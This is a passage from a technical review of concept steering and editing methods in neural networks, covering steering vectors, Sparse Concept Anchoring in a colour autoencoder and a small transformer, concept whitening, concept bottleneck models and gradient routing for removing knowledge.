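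Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose a token separately at each layer, taking the one with the most attention on the instruction. Average success over the five groups rose to 78.2%, from 49.3% when they always used the third token. They then stopped giving every instructed prompt the same label of 1, because an instruction to act afraid of snakes matters for a question about one's greatest fear but hardly for one about the colour of the sky. Labelling each prompt with the amount of attention on the instruction raised success above 90%, and the complete method steered about 95% of the concepts.

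The gain from choosing a better token could reflect a difference in spread, since different tokens have different hidden states. Relabelling changes the extracted direction but not the hidden states, so a difference in spread can't explain the gain from better labels. Both gains fit the idea that clearer examples reveal a better direction, although Davarmanesh and colleagues did not measure signal-to-noise ratios.

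### Splitting a mixed direction

More examples reduce random error in a steering vector, but they don't remove a bias that all the examples share. If most texts that illustrate a concept are about the same topic, the difference of averages will also include that topic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* shows this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 for showing the concept, following instructions and reading fluently. When about 90% of the training examples came from one cluster of topics, the centred steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

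Projection removal can clean the steering vector itself. Subtracting its component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, but this requires knowing the topic of each example. The paper's own method uses only concept labels. It centres the hidden states, then finds the directions that maximise

(average squared position of the target concept's examples) − r · (the same quantity averaged over the other concepts),

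where r sets how strongly to penalise variation that other concepts share. It then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along these directions. Under the same skewed topics, this vector scored 0.543 and had a cosine of only 0.07 with the topic direction. Steering still didn't beat simply asking. In the main AxBench comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction in the prompt scored 0.97 and the new method 0.78.

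A steering vector can also combine several parts of the target concept. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a sparse autoencoder with just 16 directions on the differences between individual hidden states, instead of on the states themselves. In Qwen2.5-7B, it split a vector for medical text into directions for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

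Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether each direction had a consistent effect by steering the model on 128 instructions, asking another language model to describe what changed, and measuring how similar the descriptions were. The separate directions were on average more consistent than the original vector in seven of eight settings. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, average similarity on the medical data rose from 0.18 to 0.46. Some of the improvement came from a filter that discarded unclear or redundant directions. The remaining directions had distinguishable effects, but they are not necessarily perpendicular, so removing one could still weaken another.

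Sometimes a concept has different directions in different contexts. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) split a concept direction into a part shared by all contexts and a perpendicular correction for each context. They tested this method, CARE, for reading and editing grammatical number, harmful requests and toxicity. In 28 of 30 settings, a version of CARE read the concept significantly more accurately than every competing method. For editing, a version of CARE performed best in 19 settings, and the plain difference in means performed best in the other 11.

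Editing along a direction can work very well even when the direction is very bad for reading the concept. In one experiment with GPT-2, 95% of the singular subjects in the training data appeared in simple constructions, and 95% of the plural subjects appeared in constructions with a relative clause. When Karlekar and colleagues reversed this pattern in the test data, the difference-in-means direction identified the subject's number correctly only 6% of the time, because it mostly tracked the type of construction. Yet in layer 11, editing along this direction was the most effective way to make the model prefer the opposite verb form, possibly because the vector contained both number and construction. Construction would then dominate the reading, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" would depend mainly on number.

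## Does shaping the space during training make later edits cleaner?

After ordinary training, researchers have to search for a concept's direction, and other concepts may lie along it too. Fraser and Wielopolski instead choose the direction beforehand and pull the concept towards it during training, a method they call Sparse Concept Anchoring. "Sparse" means that very few training examples are labelled.

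Their test network is a tiny autoencoder for colours. The encoder turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a vector with four or five coordinates and rescales it to length 1. The decoder rebuilds the three values from that vector. They edit the concept of red, which they assign to the first axis, v = (1, 0, 0, 0).

Besides reconstruction error, the training loss contains the separation term, which pushes similar representations apart, and an anchor term that applies only to examples with the label "red":

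1 − z·v.

The anchor term is 0 when z lies on the red axis, 1 when z is perpendicular to it, and 2 at the opposite end. In the main suppression runs, another term pulled vivid colours towards the plane of the first two axes, which arranged them in a colour wheel. This made the space easier to inspect, but a version without this term gave similar results.

The labels are noisy as well as rare. Pure red gets its label only 8% of the time, and other colours get it less often the further they are from red. A typical run had about 83 labels among 96,064 training examples. Because the examples are drawn repeatedly from a grid of just 512 colours, each colour comes up about 188 times, and pure red alone gets about 15 of the labels. Learning a concept from 83 labels among 96,064 different sentences would be much harder.

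### Removing red

Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks per design, each from a different random seed, and edited them in two ways. The first edit, suppression, is a form of projection removal applied while the network runs. In the network they selected, it raised the error on pure red by 0.28. The error is the average squared difference over the three colour values, each between 0 and 1, so a network that output mid-grey instead of red would score 0.25. Suppression left the six other colours in the paper's table (lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white) intact.

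The second edit permanently zeroes the weights that write to or read from the red coordinate. An output of (1, 0.01, −0.02, 0) becomes (0, 0.01, −0.02, 0), which the network then rescales to (0, 0.45, −0.89, 0), so the tiny leftover coordinates determine where red ends up. A colour perpendicular to the red axis doesn't move.

Zeroing the weights raised the error on red by 0.33, but also on cyan by 0.34. Cyan, the opposite of red on the colour wheel, was evidently represented near the other end of the red axis. Suppression spared cyan because it acts only on representations within 90 degrees of the red direction, according to *Experiment 2.4.1*, Fraser and Wielopolski's notebook for these runs. Ordinary projection removal acts on both ends of the axis and would probably have raised the error on cyan too. The suppression result was therefore clean partly because the edit was one-sided, and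 anyone could also apply a one-sided edit to a direction found after training.

To protect cyan from the permanent edit, Fraser and Wielopolski reserved the axis for red. They added two repulsion terms that apply to every example and need no labels:

z₁² and max(0, −z₁),

where z₁ is the red coordinate. The first pushes representations off the axis, and the second pushes them away from its far end. Repulsion is strong early in training and clears the axis, then weakens as the anchor pulls red into the empty space.

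This design also has a fifth coordinate and an extra hidden layer in both the encoder and the decoder. With four coordinates, vectors of length 1 form a three-dimensional surface, which has just enough dimensions for colours that vary in three ways. The vectors perpendicular to the red axis form only a two-dimensional surface, and no continuous encoder can fit a three-dimensional range of colours onto it without merging some of them, so colours other than red have to make some use of the red axis. With five coordinates, the perpendicular vectors form a three-dimensional surface, so the other colours can leave the red axis free.

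The table gives the increase in error for each edit. It includes neighbours of red that appear in *Experiment 2.4.1* and in *Experiment 2.9.1*, the notebook for the reserved design, but not in the paper's table.

| Colour | Suppression | Zeroed weights | Zeroed weights, reserved axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Orange | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pink | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Yellow | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
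| Magenta | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Teal | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Azure | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reserving the axis eliminated the damage to cyan, teal and azure, but orange and pink were still damaged in every column. Replacing orange with mid-grey would give an error of about 0.17, so an increase of 0.15 means the network lost most of its ability to reproduce orange. In *Experiment 2.5*, a single run with red as the only anchor, suppression turned red-orange into a color close to green.

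Fraser and Wielopolski want the damage to fade gradually with distance from red, which makes sense for colours because orange is partly red. In an early attempt described in *Experiment 2.10*, the anchor and the repulsion competed throughout training, and deleting the axis then hardly affected the other warm colours. They treated this sharper edit as a failure and changed the schedule to make the effect broader. Someone who wanted to remove a dangerous concept and keep its harmless neighbours might have preferred the earlier version.

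The method can also handle a concept that needs more than one direction. In another test, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to the first two of four axes, without anchoring red, and then zeroed both axes. Error rose by 0.16 to 0.33 on red, lime, cyan and purple, while black, grey and white stayed intact. The edited network reproduced vivid colours as shades of grey.

### How reliable are the edits?

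Fraser and Wielopolski measure selectivity by R², the share of the variation in error across colours that similarity to red accounts for. For suppression they square the similarity, because a projection should cause damage proportional to its square. For weight zeroing they cube it, because they observed that relationship in their results, though they have only a tentative explanation for it.

| Edit | Selected network | Mean over 60 runs | Range |
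|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.88 to 0.99 |
| Zeroed weights, reserved axis | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.98 |

Suppression worked consistently, but the permanent edit depended heavily on the random seed. The paper's main results come from the most selective of the 60 networks in each design. Fraser and Wielopolski first discarded any network that another network beat on all their measures, but this didn't affect the choice because the most selective network always survives that step.

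R² measures the pattern of damage across colours but ignores its size. Dividing every colour's error by 100 would leave R² unchanged, although the edit would then do almost nothing, so size needs a separate check. In *Experiment 2.10*, for example, which used only the first repulsion term, zeroing the axis spared cyan, but the largest error on any colour was just 0.073. An edit that badly damages orange can also get a perfect R², as long as the damage is in the expected proportion.

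The paper's other check compares the error on red with a theoretical value. If zeroing the weights sends red to a random colour, the expected error is 1/3. The observed error was close to that in both designs, but this is weak evidence that the colour was random. In *Experiment 2.4.1*, the unreserved network's total error on red is 0.33333, which is exactly the error for outputting black, yellow or magenta, since each differs from red in one of the three values. A single random colour would be unlikely to match the expected error so precisely. The paper calls these theoretical values "bounds", but they are expected errors under an assumption about the output, and suppression's error of 0.28 exceeds its bound of 0.25.

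The variation between seeds may be fixable. In *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring* (2026), Fraser reports that it went away once he specified where the edited network should map the deleted concept. This fits the rescaling example, in which tiny leftover coordinates determine the destination.

Permanent removal may also leave traces. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that an attacker could look for unusually small vectors before the rescaling step. In the example above, the vector for red has a length of only about 0.02 after the edit, which could still reveal that the input was red.

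### Did the separation term help?

The paper reports no run without the separation term. The notebooks don't contain one either, since those for both main designs and for five smaller editing tests all list the term.

Merging all the colours would have added far more to the loss through reconstruction error than through the separation penalty. If every colour shared one representation, the decoder could do no better than output mid-grey every time, with an average squared error of about 0.11. The separation penalty would be at its maximum of 1, but its weight early in the suppression runs was only about 0.01, so it would add about 0.01 to the loss. However, a decoder can learn to tell close representations apart, so reconstruction doesn't require wide spacing, and the separation term could still have affected how the colours were arranged.

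Any such effect had to last after the term was turned off. In the suppression runs, the term's weight declined over the second half of training and reached zero by step 1,425 of 1,500. The anchor's weight was also zero by then, so the model trained on reconstruction alone for the final steps. Applying the term early can still have a lasting effect, and Fraser and Wielopolski report that they could not find good settings with constant weights.

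*DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, an earlier project overview by the same authors, describes a small counterexample to their claim that representations cluster without guidance. A network that encoded bright, saturated colours in two dimensions arranged the hues in a colour wheel, even though it had no separation term or concept labels, only the rescaling to length 1. A later network in three dimensions also lacked a repulsion term. Both would have been useful comparisons for editing, but the overview lists interventions as future work.

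The results from the two main designs suggest that placement is the important factor. Zeroing the red axis damaged cyan even though the separation term was present, so that term had not given red an axis to itself. Reserving the axis solved the problem, but it made the use of directions less even, whereas spreading makes it more even. If representations cover the sphere evenly in five dimensions, the average of z₁² is 0.2. The repulsion term pushes this value towards 0 for every colour, and only the anchor keeps reds on the axis. The reserved design also had an extra dimension and more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the repulsion terms.

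The paper does not report two comparisons that would settle much of this. The first is to train the anchored network with and without the separation term, then apply the same edits to both versions. The second is to train the autoencoder without an anchor, use the same 83 labels to fit a red direction afterwards, and remove that direction. The second comparison matters for the whole method because a colour autoencoder might have an easily removable red direction even without an anchor.

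### Anchoring in a transformer

Fraser has since moved on to a small transformer with 64-dimensional hidden states. It learns equations such as "red + blue = purple" with a vocabulary of 216 colours. Labels now mark an equation as containing red without identifying the token, much as a label might mark a paragraph as concerning a dangerous topic.

In the first anchored version, a probe could find red in the expected place, but the other colours had also moved towards the anchor. Fraser then restored the repulsion from the reserved axis, and separately tried applying the anchor only to the first colour in each equation. Both changes helped, the second more than the first. In ordinary text, nobody would know which token to anchor, so he replaced the first-colour restriction with a rule that concentrates the pull on whichever hidden states are already closest to the anchor. The rule found the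 red token whether it came first or second.

The model remained about as accurate at mixing colours as one without an anchor. In his final survey of settings, Fraser covers anchor strength, the rule for choosing tokens and the amount of repulsion from the axis, but doesn't mention a pairwise separation term. He found that the anchor's weight could stay constant during training, but the repulsion had to vary. With constant repulsion of the same total strength, the model lost the gradual ordering from red to less red colours.

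These results show that Fraser can place a concept in a transformer with little loss in task performance. He had not yet tested an edit when he reported them, so they don't establish whether he can remove the concept cleanly.

Fraser argues that anchoring makes it possible to bound an edit's side effects from the geometry in advance. Projection removal moves a representation of length 1 by the size of its cosine with the concept direction, so a state 80 degrees from the red axis moves by 0.17. That distance follows from the geometry, but the effect on the output also depends on how later layers respond, and the argument for the autoencoder assumes that its decoder is roughly linear. The autoencoder's decoder also gets all its information about a colour from the one edited vector. The argument is harder to extend to a transformer, because information about red can reach the answer through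 other tokens and layers.

### Whitening and bottlenecks

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, combines spreading and placement in a single layer of an image classifier. The layer computes

z′ = QW(z − μ),

where μ is the average representation, W whitens the data, and Q is a rotation. Training chooses Q so that example images of each concept score highly on that concept's axis. Since whitened data is equally spread under every rotation, only the labelled images determine which axis represents which concept.

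Even with labels, the rotation can't separate every pair of concepts, because rotations preserve angles. If the examples of two concepts point in directions with a cosine of 0.5 after whitening, no rotation can align both with perpendicular axes. Fraser and Wielopolski describe concept whitening as requiring moderate supervision (a set of examples for each concept) and as not hurting the classifier's performance. Neither property shows that removing one axis would leave the other concepts intact.

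A concept bottleneck model controls more strictly where each concept is represented. In the original version, by Koh and colleagues (2020), a middle layer has one unit for each named concept, and the final prediction depends only on those units. A bird classifier might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then name the species. A user edits a concept by overwriting its unit's value, and the later layers compute the prediction using the new value. The original version required a label for every concept on every training example, but later versions need far fewer labels.

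A unit named for one concept can still carry information about others. If a network outputs 0.8 for the blue wings of one species and 0.9 for the blue wings of another, later layers can use the difference to identify the species. Overwriting both values with 1 then removes information about species as well. Fraser and Wielopolski cite Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), who found that named units may not correspond to meaningful features of the input.

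Pushing representations apart can help. Sheth and Kahou (2023) add a loss that separates the representations of different concepts and draws together those of the same concept. According to Fraser and Wielopolski, this improves disentanglement. But the loss uses concept labels to decide what to separate, while the separation term in the colour autoencoder treats all pairs of examples alike. The result is therefore not evidence that spreading representations without labels helps.

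Generating open-ended text takes far more information than a short list of concepts can carry. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) therefore adds unlabelled units alongside the concept units, and trains them against a classifier that is trained to detect the concepts in them. Without this step, the model could store politeness in both places, and changing the politeness unit would leave a second copy in use. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B (2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters, similarly divides its hidden states into labelled concepts, concepts discovered during training and a remainder. In both designs, a clean edit depends on keeping the concept out of the unlabelled part, much as deleting red depended on keeping cyan off the red axis.

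### Routing the gradients

*SCA2*, the code repository for Fraser's transformer project, names gradient routing as the closest existing method. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the loss unchanged and controls which weights each example can update. For instance, a developer can let texts about virology update only one block of weights and delete that block after training.

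A small calculation shows why missing labels matter. Suppose two blocks contribute amounts a and b to the network's output for a concept, the correct total is 1, and both amounts start at 0. Labelled examples update only the first block, while unlabelled ones update both equally. If a share p of the concept's examples have labels, b grows at (1 − p) times the rate of a, and training ends with

a = 1/(2 − p) and b = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

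With complete labels, b is 0, and deleting the first block removes the concept entirely. If a tenth of the labels are missing, about 9% of the concept remains in the second block, and if half are missing, a third remains. Cloud and colleagues argue that less can remain in real networks because the chosen weights also come to handle unlabelled examples of the concept, an effect they call absorption.

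They also used gradient routing to place a concept on an axis. While training a language model, they blocked the gradients for predicting the token "California" in all but one coordinate of the hidden states in its middle layers. That coordinate became associated with California, but also with other states such as Oregon and Colorado, much as orange had moved along with red. The experiment used no term that pushed representations apart, so such a term isn't necessary for placing a concept in a language model.

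Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested Selective Gradient Masking, a refined version of gradient routing, in models with up to a few hundred million parameters. They removed one language from a model trained on two, and knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method gave a better trade-off between removing the target and keeping everything else than either the earlier form of gradient routing or filtering the target out of the training data.

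Restoring the deleted knowledge by further training took seven times as many steps as it did after RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a finished model by redirecting its hidden states towards random directions. This result supports deciding before training where a concept will be stored, at least when the aim is lasting removal. However, the difficulty of relearning a concept doesn't show whether deleting it also removed useful neighbouring concepts.
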